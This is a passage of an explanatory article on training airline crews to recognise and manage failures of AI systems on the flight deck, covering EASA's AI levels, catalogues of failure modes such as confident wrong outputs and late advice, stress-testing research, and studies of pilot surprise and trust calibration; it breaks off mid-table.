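# Scenario-based and failure-mode training for human–AI teams in aviation

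## Pilots, AI systems and how flight crews are trained

Airline pilots practise for equipment failures mostly in simulators, because serious failures in flight are rare. Scenario-based and failure-mode training for human–AI teams extends that practice to AI systems. A human–AI team is one or more people and an AI system that share a task and depend on each other to complete it. In the training, an instructor puts a crew into a realistic flight situation in which the AI gives wrong, late or unusable output, and the crew has to notice the problem and manage it. Few AI systems of this kind have reached flight decks, so researchers have mostly studied faults in conventional automation or in stand-ins for AI, and many of their participants are not airline pilots.

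### Conventional automation

An autopilot holds values that the pilot selects, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. It compares the selected value with the measured one many times a second and moves the aircraft's control surfaces to reduce the difference. It has different modes for holding an altitude, climbing at a set speed and following a radio beam down to the runway. A display in front of the pilots shows which mode is active.

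The flight management system is a computer that calculates the aircraft's path, speeds and fuel from the route the crew load, a database of waypoints and runways, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds. It then sends targets to the autopilot and the automatic throttle. Loading the route takes little work on modern airliners, as Mohrmann (2026) describes in *Solving the brittleness problem*, a preprint on the changing role of the pilot. Dispatchers can send the flight plan by data link, and the crew mostly confirm the results. In his account, pilots are left with monitoring because automation has gradually taken over their other tasks. Autopilots began carrying out actions in the 1950s, warning systems took over part of the work of generating options from the 1960s, and since the 1990s alerting systems have also brought up the checklist that matches a fault.

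These systems follow rules that engineers wrote. The same mode with the same inputs does the same thing every time, and a specialist can trace why. Pilots can still experience an automation surprise, in which the system behaves differently from what they expected, often after a mode change that nobody noticed. Even then, an instructor can find the rule behind the behaviour in the manual and teach it.

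### Learned systems

In machine learning, a system's behaviour comes from examples that the developer supplies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the company Daedalean's visual landing system for light aircraft as a worked example in the second issue of its machine learning guidance, published in March 2024. A neural network finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera, and a display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. To train the network, people marked the four corners of the runway in each image of a large collection, rather than writing a rule for what a runway looks like. A training program then adjusted the network's internal numbers to bring its output close to those marks. The developers also made sure that the test images included runways the network had not trained on.

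Such a network produces estimates, and the landing system attaches an uncertainty and a validity flag to each of its outputs. Determining when the estimates stop being good is harder. An autopilot's limits are numbers in a manual, such as a maximum crosswind for an automatic landing. Daedalean's system also has stated limits (daytime, good visibility, hard-surface runways), and its developers list the conditions they expect to matter, including altitude, distance, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the image. But the input is a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, which contains 786,432 values. Nobody can tell in advance from a short list of conditions whether the network will have difficulty with a particular wet runway with a low sun behind it.

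According to the preprint *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), pilots cannot follow an AI's reasoning, however much theory they are taught, unless the system has a layer that explains it. That is probably right, but pilots do not read the code of a flight management system either; they learn what it does in the situations they meet. The situations that matter are harder to list for a machine-learning system, which is the best reason to think practice with failures could teach pilots something a manual cannot.

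These systems do not all keep learning in flight, although people often assume they do. *Training Challenges in Human – Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation* (Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry, 2026), the fullest recent argument for new training, describes learning systems that "modify internal representations over time". EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that the developer has frozen by the time of approval, and it excludes learning during operation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue that adds reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and reward. A developer can finish that process in a simulator and freeze the result, so a system trained this way need not keep learning in flight.

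A frozen model can still become less reliable because the world around it changes. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, warns that learned systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context and data quality, and to model updates. Even so, a frozen model is better for an instructor than one that keeps learning. It normally gives the same output for the same recorded inputs, so a simulator can reproduce a failure for one crew after another. What a crew has learned about one version may stop being true after an update, but the airline knows when the update happens.

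### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how much of the deciding and acting they take over from the person. Level 1 is assistance, Level 2 is human–AI teaming and Level 3 is advanced automation.

| Level | What the AI system does | Pilot's authority | Flight-deck example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Camera-based landing guidance |
| 1B | Supports a choice that the pilot makes | Full | Radio-frequency suggestion, taken from air traffic control speech, for the pilot to accept or amend |
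| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under the pilot's direction | Full | Automatic taxiing with obstacle avoidance |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself; tasks can change hands during the flight | Partial | Proxima, a virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts; a person can override it after an alert | Limited | None; EASA's example is an operator supervising a fleet of drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | None |

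The step from 2A to 2B is bigger than the labels suggest, because the division of tasks is no longer fixed in advance and the pilot and the system can redivide the work as they pursue a shared goal. In EASA's illustration of a descent, the AI manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot handles attitude and trim. Proxima would go much further. According to AIN's *EASA addresses AI implementation updated concept paper* (2024), it could extend the landing gear, oversee navigation and radio communication, track the pilot's workload and mental state, and identify and manage failures.

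Pilot training hardly covers Level 3 yet. The closest cockpit example in the 2024 guidance is a version of Daedalean's landing system coupled to an autopilot. EASA would classify this version as Level 2 or 3, and the flight tests did not include it.

Some people have long argued that AI in the cockpit is just more automation. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* suggests that this argument may stop holding between 2A and 2B. If that is right, training experiments that use failures of conventional automation should be a fair guide to training pilots for a landing aid or an automatic taxi system, but a weaker guide to training them for an AI co-pilot that negotiates.

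### AI on flight decks in late 2026

Learned systems have only a small confirmed role on flight decks. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA lists assistance to aircrew among the areas in which AI is "already being explored", expects near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic", and names no product in service. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* treats Level 1A support as already existing in January 2025, and states that no civil aviation system then shared tasks with people on its own initiative. EASA's 2026 paper reports no change on that point. Any learned system in routine service today therefore probably does Level 1 work.

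Trials and research have covered more advanced systems. In 2022, the US Federal Aviation Administration reported on flight tests of Daedalean's landing system. EASA has studied automatic taxiing in partnership with Boeing. Research groups have built prototypes that help pilots recover from being startled, find a safe alternate airport in bad weather, or manage an unstable approach.

Proxima is still a proposal, and EASA calls it a virtual use case. The AI co-pilot that would replace the second pilot in single-pilot operations is also still a proposal.

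According to its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA already applies its AI guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project. For now, EASA will not accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels, which cover software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The general rules for AI Levels 1 and 2 are still a proposal, dated November 2025.

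### How airline pilots train

A type rating qualifies a pilot to fly one type of aircraft, such as the Airbus A320. The course starts with the aircraft's systems, taught in a classroom or on a computer, and moves to procedures in a simple training device. Pilots then practice normal flying and a long list of failures in a full flight simulator, and take a test at the end. Those with enough experience can do the whole course without flying the real aircraft, and first land it on a passenger flight beside a training captain.

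Pilots then take recurrent simulator checks for the rest of their careers, typically every six months. An examiner watches the crew fly required manoeuvres, such as an engine failure on take-off or an approach on one engine, and a pilot who does not meet the standard must retrain before flying passengers again. Pilots rely heavily on these checks to maintain their skills in handling failures, because routine flights give them so little practice. Mohrmann cites an industry figure of 1.13 accidents per million flights for 2019.

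In line-oriented flight training, which US airlines began to use in the 1970s, a full crew flies a complete trip in the simulator instead of working through a list of manoeuvres. The trip runs in real time, with the paperwork, radio calls and weather, and a problem develops during the flight. The instructor plays air traffic control and the cabin crew, and does not stop the session to correct anyone, leaving discussion until afterwards. This is the closest precedent for AI failure scenarios among the established formats, because a misleading recommendation only makes sense in the context of a flight with a history and a destination.

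In competency-based training and assessment, the instructor judges a small set of competencies, such as communication, workload management, and problem solving and decision-making, rather than ticking off manoeuvres. Each competency has a list of observable behaviours. Mohrmann quotes one from the workload list of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport: "Manages and recovers from interruptions, distractions, variations and failures effectively". An instructor could apply that line unchanged to a crew dealing with a failing AI system, but it doesn't describe what recovering well would look like.

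Evidence-based training, or EBT, applies the competency approach to recurrent training and uses operational data to choose the content. Analysts study accident reports, incident reports and recorded flight data to find what crews struggle with on each generation of aircraft, and the programme concentrates on those problems. A module usually has an evaluation, a block of manoeuvres, and scenarios for developing the weaker competencies. EBT has a gap in covering AI failures because systems that have barely entered service have produced almost no operational data.

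### The case for practising with ambiguous AI

Ziakkas and colleagues, at Coventry University, Turkish Airlines' training centre and Purdue University, want airlines to fill that gap deliberately. They argue that confusion about an AI system differs from classic mode confusion because a pilot may be unsure why the system is doing something and whether its reasoning still fits the purpose of the flight, as well as what it is doing. Such confusion can go unnoticed until the safety margin has shrunk. They therefore call for scenarios that introduce ambiguous AI behaviour "without clear right or wrong answers", in which crews practise voicing their uncertainty and checking or challenging a recommendation. The debriefing would cover how the crew managed the confusion as well as what they got wrong. The paper's online abstract also lists "structured failure-mode exploration" among the essential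 approaches.

The paper makes a qualitative argument, using an interpretive method and organising its proposals around a standard model of course design. It reports no sample of pilots, no measurements and no test of any training. Its preferred scenario would also be difficult to test, because a crew's decision to follow the AI is hard to score when nobody can say whether the AI was right.

In *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era*, Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026) call for scenarios that are easier to score, in which the AI gives incomplete, delayed or conflicting advice and the pilot has to resolve the disagreement under time pressure. They cite a 64% improvement in task success from earlier work by two members of the team. That figure compares mean scores of 4.6 for structured requests to an AI assistant and 2.8 for unstructured ones, so it is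 evidence about how pilots phrase questions, not about practice with failures.

Both papers rest on the assumption that practising with AI failures in training makes pilots better at handling them. This may be true, but crews could also come to distrust a system that is usually right, or learn to spot only the failures they practised.

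## What an AI failure mode is and how to list them

An AI failure mode is a describable way in which an AI system's output, timing or communication can be wrong or unusable for the task. To train crews on a failure, an instructor needs a description precise enough to reproduce it. Such a description can be hard to get because people use "failure" to mean what went wrong inside the system, what the pilot saw or what happened to the aircraft.

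### Causes, failure modes and effects

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway, illustrates the difference. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A conventional controller uses those two estimates to steer. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran TaxiNet more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, varying the weather, the time of day and the starting position. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and then stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. No pilots took part, and Boeing never intended this prototype for service.

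TaxiNet did badly on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves into the camera's view shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, and the runs that had failed succeeded. In these afternoon runs, the shadow was the cause, the wrong position estimate was the failure mode, and drifting away from the centreline was the effect. A crew can't do much about a shadow, and by the time the aircraft drifts they may have little room left, so training should teach them to catch the wrong estimate.

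An automation surprise can happen while everything is working. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) points out that today's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, deliberately gives no climb or descend instructions close to the ground. A pilot who expects one there will be surprised, even though nothing has failed. A real failure may not surprise the crew if they accept a wrong output because it looks normal.

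Misuse starts with the user. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest asking whether the user means to use the output as the designer intended. A pilot who follows a daylight-only landing aid at dusk is misusing it. If the aid then shows a wrong approach path, the wrong path is the failure mode and the misuse is a cause of it.

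### Late, confusing and unlucky advice

Correct advice that arrives too late is a failure, because the crew can't use it. To judge whether advice was too late, an instructor needs a deadline set in advance, such as the last moment at which the aircraft has enough fuel to divert to another airport. Without one, the instructor can only say that the advice felt slow.

Correct advice that the crew can't understand is a failure for the same reason, but whether advice is understandable depends on the reader. A recommendation that confuses a new first officer may be clear to a captain who has used the system for a year. A fair test is whether a crew with normal training could understand the advice in the time they had.

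The most difficult case is advice that is sound on average but wrong on a particular flight. Larwood and colleagues define accuracy as the probability of an acceptable response to an input from a given distribution. A system can therefore meet its promised accuracy of 99% and still fail the one crew in a hundred that gets a wrong answer. If an AI adviser recommends an airport with a good forecast and fog forms anyway, that is bad luck rather than a failure, because the advice was right on the information available. The same recommendation is a failure if the adviser already had reports of falling visibility and gave them no weight. To tell these apart, an instructor has to know what information the AI had, as well as how the flight ended.

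### What a pilot can observe

Engineers often classify failures by the input that leads to them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) does this for a camera-based landing system, separating images taken outside the system's design conditions, images within those conditions but unlike the training images, and images that resemble the training images but still produce an error. This helps engineers decide what to monitor. Pilots never see the training images, so a list for pilot training should start from what pilots can notice in the cockpit. Seven modes cover most of what they can notice, although the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

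When an AI system gives a wrong output with high confidence, the output looks just like a correct one. TaxiNet's errors on bright afternoons were close to this kind of failure, because a pilot would have had little reason to doubt the system in such good light. Dario and colleagues note that neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong, and that engineers can rarely work out why an ordinary-looking image produced an error.

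A system can also produce an output outside its operational design domain, EASA's term for the conditions the developers designed for. The landing example of Dario and colleagues, like Daedalean's system, is limited to daylight and good weather. It also needs distinctive runway markings, an unobstructed runway and an aircraft within 3 nautical miles, inside a defined cone around the approach path. A pilot can easily check the weather, but other limits are less obvious. Two parallel runways on a sunny day are normal to a pilot, but the first version of LARD, a public collection of runway images for training such networks, covered only airports with a single runway. Airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic, according to *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026). That version adds multi-runway airports but still assumes good weather. These sources describe limits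 but do not record a system in service failing beyond them.

Silence is hard to interpret, because a system with nothing to report and a system that has missed something can look the same. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025), for example, describes an early drone landing system that often lost sight of its landing marker during descent in simulation. A safety monitor can also cause silence by rejecting a doubtful image, which leaves the pilot with no guidance instead of wrong guidance. That is usually preferable, but Dario and colleagues also count it as a drawback when a monitor rejects good images by mistake.

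Late output has been timed in AIRHILT, a simulator for testing assistants that process radio calls, camera images and aircraft positions. Garib and colleagues tested a trial assistant on conflicts in which two aircraft were using the same runway. The first spoken warning came on average about 7.7 seconds after the conflict began, and turning speech into text alone took about 5.9 seconds. They had not tried to make the assistant fast, and they have not yet tested it with pilots, so nobody knows whether a crew could have used the warning.

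Either a person or the assistant can get an instruction wrong. In one AIRHILT scenario, the tower clears an aircraft to land on runway 01, the pilot reads back runway 19, and the controller says "roger". The assistant has to catch the mistake. The assistant could also mishear the clearance itself, and the trial version asks for clarification when its confidence in the words is low. The preliminary results give no count of misheard clearances. Garib and colleagues warn that the usual measure of speech recognition errors, the share of words transcribed incorrectly, does not show how those errors affect a crew in a critical moment.

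There is less evidence about unstable advice on the flight deck. Larwood and colleagues distinguish a system that gives different answers to the same input from one whose answer changes a lot after a small change in the input. They give the example of a light that is green above 50% and red below it, and so flickers when the value hovers around 50%. The closest aviation test result comes from a prototype of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. In a simulated encounter described in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the prototype reversed its instruction too late for the pilots to respond. This is weak evidence about systems that keep changing their recommendations, because it is a single reversal and may have been justified.

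The evidence for software updates as a failure mode is stronger, and it again comes from TaxiNet. Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on a wider range of images, and 82% of runs then met the requirement. The aircraft still had trouble where another runway crossed its own, so they trained the network further with extra images of the crossing, but the success rate fell to 73%. A different retrained version did better near the crossing but worse along the rest of the runway. An update that is better on average can therefore be worse in places where pilots trusted the old version.

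### From an activity diagram to a list of failures

Larwood and colleagues, at the engineering company Synoptix, offer a way to find failure modes before a system exists. In their invented air traffic control example, an AI system recommends where to fit an unplanned arrival into the landing sequence. The example is loosely based on a December 2023 incident in which a Boeing 787 declared a fuel emergency and missed a chance to land earlier because the controller was dealing with a complex situation and a high workload.

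The analyst begins by drawing a diagram of the activity, with one lane for the controller and one for the AI. Each goes through a cycle of observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting. Each works out a place for the extra aircraft, and the controller chooses between the two places.

Next, the analyst marks every point where an action by the AI or the human passes something to the other. For example, the AI's "recommend new landing sequence" leads to the controller's "observe landing sequence recommendation". At each exchange, the analyst asks a set of general questions about accuracy, bias, variability, stability, how the system handles uncertainty, and whether its performance declines gradually near the limits of its design conditions.

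The analyst then rewrites each general failure for the specific task. "Output is unstable" becomes a recommended landing sequence that changes frequently. "Output is not understandable in a timely manner" becomes two entries, one for a recommendation that makes no sense to the controller and one for a recommendation that takes too long to understand.

Finally, the analyst traces each failure through the diagram, forwards to its effects and backwards to its causes. If the recommendation makes no sense, the controller loses the AI's help. After several such failures, the controller may stop looking at the recommendations, or may start accepting them without understanding them. Larwood and colleagues find two possible causes: data near the edge of the system's design conditions, and a sequence that keeps changing after small changes in the input. The changing sequence is also listed as a failure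 mode in its own row of the table, so whether something is a cause or a failure mode depends partly on which exchange the analyst is looking at.

The method is useful because it starts from the work people do, and an airline could apply it to a cockpit without knowing how the AI works inside. But Larwood and colleagues present it as a proposal and do not compare its lists with those analysts produce without it. They also say their questions are not exhaustive. None of the general questions directly covers silence or software updates, and they leave fuller coverage of timing for later work. An analyst preparing pilot training would need to add all three.

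### An invented example: the diversion adviser

In this invented example, an airliner is holding near its destination because a thunderstorm has closed the airport. An AI adviser ranks nearby airports by weather, runway, fuel and facilities, and shows a confidence figure beside the top-ranked one. The crew decide where to go.

In the main exchanges, the crew makes a request, the adviser gives a ranking, and the crew accepts it or asks again. Asking what could go wrong with the ranking gives at least these five failure modes.

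| Failure mode | In this flight | Cue | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong output | Recommends Airport A with 95% confidence, although its only long runway closed an hour ago | None on the adviser's display | Ask air traffic control which runways are open at A |
| Output outside design conditions | Uses the normal landing distance, although a flap fault has made it longer | The fault is on the aircraft's warning display but not in the adviser's list of inputs | Calculate the landing distance with the fault |
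| Unstable advice | Keeps switching its first choice between A and B | The ranking changes while the weather and fuel barely do | Compare the fuel and weather margins at A and B |
| Silence | Gives no new ranking after visibility at A falls below the landing limit | The time of the last update stays the same | Get the latest weather for A |
| Late output | Recommends B using the fuel on board when the crew asked | The adviser's fuel figure is higher than the gauge reading | Recalculate the fuel to B from the present position |

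Some of these checks take seconds. If the adviser took six minutes to answer and the aircraft burns 40 kilograms of fuel a minute, its fuel figure will be 240 kilograms too high, and the crew can see the error by looking at the gauge. The confident wrong output is much harder to catch because nothing about it prompts the crew to check. The crew also need an independent source. If the adviser's error came from an out-of-date list of airport notices, a crew who check the same list will only find the same error.

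Two of the seven modes are missing from the table. A pilot would easily spot a misread request if the adviser repeated what it had understood, but might miss it otherwise. A software update might leave no cue during a single flight, unless the pilot remembered how the adviser used to behave in similar weather.

### Scenarios from incident reports

Weather, flight phase and other demands on the crew turn a failure into a scenario, and incident reports are a good source of these details. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes HaGen, a tool that uses these reports to generate new scenarios.

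The user chooses an outcome, such as a diversion. A language model then lists contributing factors and writes a short story connecting them, and the tool links the result to the most similar real reports. Mascia and colleagues sampled 9,964 reports, set aside 1,993 for testing and tried three small language models in 12 configurations. The version they chose was given three past reports with the same outcome before writing each scenario. Thirteen percent of its outputs were invalid, for example because they had the wrong outcome or used a nonexistent category. Another version produced only 4% invalid outputs, but its scenarios were much less like real ones.

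To judge realism, they compared each scenario with the most similar report among those they had set aside. For the chosen version, about 46% of the factors found in either the scenario or that report appeared in both. Established methods that generate only the list of factors did about as well, and random selection did worse.

A second version, HaGen+, chooses the factors with a separate search and uses the language model only to write the story. This removes invalid lists of factors and makes story quality more consistent. The search gives higher scores to combinations with precedents. For two factors, it checks whether each has occurred with the chosen outcome and whether both have occurred with it together. If each has occurred with the outcome but the two have never done so together, the combination scores one out of two.

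This validation measures how closely the scenarios resemble past reports. No pilots or safety experts rated them, and a scenario could match an old report closely and still make no operational sense. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that people report what they noticed and survived. They also define a novel scenario as a new combination of factors, not a previously unknown failure mode. For AI training, HaGen is therefore probably more useful for supplying the conditions around a failure, such as a storm, a tired crew or a busy radio, than for finding the failure itself. An instructor would still have to turn the scenario into a simulator session.

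### Searching for rare failures

Simulation can find failures that nobody has reported. Random simulation is inefficient because a mature system might fail only once in an enormous number of runs. In adaptive stress testing, a program instead learns which events are most likely to make the system fail.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, whose instructions come from computer optimisation rather than training on examples. Their simulator contained the aircraft, the collision-avoidance system and model pilots. At each step, the search chose how the pilots manoeuvred when no instruction was limiting them. It then scored the whole encounter by how close the aircraft came and how probable the chosen manoeuvres were, and used more of its later runs to explore the promising sequences. They wanted to find the most likely route to a failure, since almost any system will fail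 if another aircraft manoeuvres wildly enough. The search doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so it can also test a neural network. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applies the same approach to a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft.

In this study, a near mid-air collision meant two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search produced near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. The encounters began in dangerous positions and the search was designed to make them worse, so these figures are not accident rates. In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the model pilot took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb began from below the other. In another, all three aircraft received the same instruction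 and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about that problem and were working on it.

A variant of the method looks for situations in which a new system fails and the old one does not. Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS in 2,700 starting situations and found such failures in ten, all operationally rare. ACAS X was much safer overall. An airline could ask a developer for the same comparison after each update to an AI adviser, to see which parts of the training need to change.

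The results depend on the simulator. Lee and colleagues' simulated pilots always obeyed an instruction after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures that begin with a pilot doubting the system. When the search found no collision, the researchers could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed something. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) addresses part of this problem by treating simulations that take little compute as biased evidence and correcting them with a limited number of tests on the target system.

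### Failures that are not on the list

A common objection to listing failures is that the ones that matter most are those nobody thought to list. Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026), in *The Role of Safety Management Systems*, argue that AI systems may fail in new and unexpected ways, so airlines should guard against known failures, monitor how the systems perform and preserve the ability to recover. They offer no data, but a study of small drones provides some. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), an automated search found seven types of failure in a drone's changes between flight modes. The development team had found only one of them in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights. When the researchers tried six of the seven on real drones, four of the failures behaved as they had in simulation.

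This is good evidence against relying on a list that experts write from memory, but weaker evidence against listing what pilots can observe, because an unexpected cause can still produce a familiar failure mode. An expert could have listed "wrong position, no warning" without predicting that TaxiNet would have trouble with its own shadow. However, such a broad entry covers almost anything and gives a pilot little idea of when to be suspicious. A list should therefore pair each broad mode with a few specific examples, including some from automated searches.

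Failures can also combine. Lee and colleagues rarely found a single cause behind a near mid-air collision, and the diversion adviser could easily be both late and wrong. Airlines can add combinations to the list as crews report them. Crews are least likely to report confident but wrong outputs that they accepted without noticing the error, so someone will have to look for those in recorded flight data.

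## What counts as handling an AI failure well

A flight's outcome is a poor guide to how well the crew handled an AI failure. A crew can land safely without ever noticing the failure, or catch it and then run low on fuel because they spend too long investigating it. Training therefore needs a more detailed target that covers the five parts of handling a failure: noticing it, diagnosing it, deciding how far to rely on the system, keeping the flight safe, and using the system again when that is justified.

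When the diversion adviser recommends Airport A, whose only long runway is closed, the crew notice the failure by asking air traffic control, and diagnose it by realising that the adviser is using an old list of airport notices. They need to know which outputs depend on the list, but not why it is old. The ranking of airports is now doubtful, but the fuel figures are probably still good, so the crew can keep using those figures and check the runways themselves. Meanwhile, one pilot keeps flying the holding pattern and watching the fuel. If the list updates and the next few runway checks agree with it, the crew can go back to using the ranking.

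Crews won't always do these things in that order. A crew low on fuel can handle a failure well by rejecting the recommendation, picking an airport themselves and leaving the diagnosis to engineers on the ground. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues point out in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper on electric air taxis, that a pilot can step in only with enough time, situational awareness and skill. Training can improve awareness and skill, but if a failure leaves no time to respond, the system's designers have to solve the problem.

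### Surprise and startle

Landman (2019), in a doctoral thesis on how pilots respond to unexpected events, distinguishes "startle" from "surprise", which people often use to mean the same thing. Startle is a fast stress reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a gunshot. The first measurable responses, including blinking and tensing of the face and neck, begin within 10 to 20 milliseconds. Surprise is slower, and happens when an event doesn't match what a person expected and they can't immediately explain it. Lightning can startle a pilot even when they expected it in a thunderstorm, while an autopilot that quietly changes mode can cause surprise without startle.

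Some emergencies both startle and surprise the crew. This probably happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, according to Inside Science's *When Pilots are Startled or Surprised Bad Things Can Happen* (2018). The autopilot disconnected in a storm at night, the instruments gave conflicting readings and stall alarms sounded. One pilot pushed the nose down while the other pulled it up, and the aircraft fell into the Atlantic.

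Surprise seems to be more common than startle. US incident reports from 1994 to 2013 include 902 of surprise and 134 of startle, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*. These counts depend on what people chose to report and are not rates per flight.

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tested how much startle and surprise each interfere with thinking. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight short scenarios alone in a simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. The events included an engine failure, a lightning strike and a main flight display that went blank. While flying, the pilots listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Afterwards, they rated how startled and how surprised they had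 been on five-point scales. Responses were about 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle, after the researchers allowed for differences between pilots and scenarios. Surprise had no significant effect.

This is weak evidence that surprise is harmless. Clicking in response to numbers measures spare attention, not whether a pilot understands what has gone wrong. The blank display surprised pilots much more than it startled them, but they still had a backup display and a view outside, so they had little to work out. Chen and colleagues suggest their events may not have been complex enough to make pilots rethink the situation. A wrong recommendation from an AI adviser would make no noise but could require a lot of rethinking.

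### Replacing a wrong frame

Landman uses the idea of a frame to explain this rethinking. A frame is a mental structure, such as a story or a plan, that connects separate pieces of information and gives them meaning. Pilots build frames from experience, and the active frame guides what they look at, how they interpret it and what they do next. They are surprised when something differs enough from the frame. They can miss a small mismatch, especially if the frame makes it seem unlikely.

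A surprised pilot then tries to explain the mismatch, a process psychologists call sensemaking. Suppose the crew have accepted the adviser's recommendation of Airport A, and then hear another aircraft turn away from A. If they misheard, they can keep their frame. If A is open but busy, they only need to add a detail. But if the runway has closed and the adviser doesn't have that information, they have to replace the frame, because it assumed the adviser's information was current. That also casts doubt on other advice they have accepted.

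People tend to avoid replacing a frame, and stress makes replacing it harder. Stress draws attention towards apparent threats, leaves less room in working memory and pushes people towards familiar, simple solutions. In Landman's account, the confusion comes from the mismatch between the frame and the situation, and stress makes it harder to resolve.

Her thesis tests part of this account in an experiment also published as *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty pilots recovered from a simulated stall, in which the wings lose lift, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. Despite having just had refresher training, they had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall was a surprise. All 20 immediately tried to level the wings both times, although the procedure does not tell them to do so at that point.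 Knowing a procedure evidently doesn't ensure that pilots can use it well when surprised. *Models of Automation surprise* adds some support from outside the simulator, reporting that data from a field study fitted a sensemaking model well.

The model also implies that training shouldn't try to eliminate surprise, because a pilot who isn't surprised by a wrong recommendation may have either anticipated it or missed it.

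### How well pilots explain surprising automation

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain cases in which conventional automation worked as designed but did something unexpected. Each pilot received three of the five cases, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable. The researchers accepted an explanation if it gave an accurate cause, even if the pilot didn't describe how that cause produced the behaviour.

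| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam leading to the runway, then turned back | The turn was too sharp for the autopilot's normal bank angle | 83.1% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | The autopilot had already begun to capture the earlier altitude and ignored the new one | 49.4% |
| Climbed straight ahead after take-off although the pilot had selected a turn | The autopilot holds the take-off track until a set height | 48.3% |
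| Kept its heading after a change of runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route | 29.2% |
| Missed the height limits on a programmed descent | The aircraft's position, height and speed made the limits unreachable, by a calculation the pilot couldn't see | 21.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but those figures match numbers of pilots in its results table, not percentages.

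Pilots did best when the automation had a problem that also arises in flying by hand. A pilot who has turned too late onto a runway's approach path can understand why an autopilot might overshoot it. Pilots did worst when the answer depended on data and calculations inside the flight management computer. Problems with an AI adviser would probably resemble these harder cases, because pilots usually can't see how it weighs its inputs.

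The pilots had between 205 and 20,500 flight hours, but their hours, years of flying and rank didn't predict how well they explained the cases. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, however, pilots with more flight hours slowed down less on the number task. Experience may help pilots keep some attention free during a failure without helping them understand it, although the two studies used very different tasks. Senior captains may therefore need as much training in diagnosis as other pilots.

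Mauro and colleagues want pilots to learn four things about each automation mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. The same approach would work for an AI adviser. Crews who know that the adviser gets runway closures from a periodically updated list have a reason to check with air traffic control, even if they know nothing about neural networks.

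A written questionnaire tests diagnosis without the pressure of a flight, and pilots often cope with events they might struggle to explain. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each has about three automation surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed or altitude. The survey covered conventional automation and relied on pilots' own accounts, which leave out surprises they forgot and errors they never noticed.

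### Missed failures and wrong overrides

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to the system's reliability in the situation at hand. A pilot can err by accepting wrong AI output (a missed failure) or by rejecting correct output (a wrong override). Training that reduces one kind of error can easily increase the other.

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 1% of uses. A pilot catches 80% of its errors and rejects 5% of its correct advice. After training, the pilot catches 95% of the errors but rejects 10% of the correct advice. In 1,000 uses, the system is wrong 10 times and right 990 times, which gives these results:

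| Per 1,000 uses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 8 | 9.5 |
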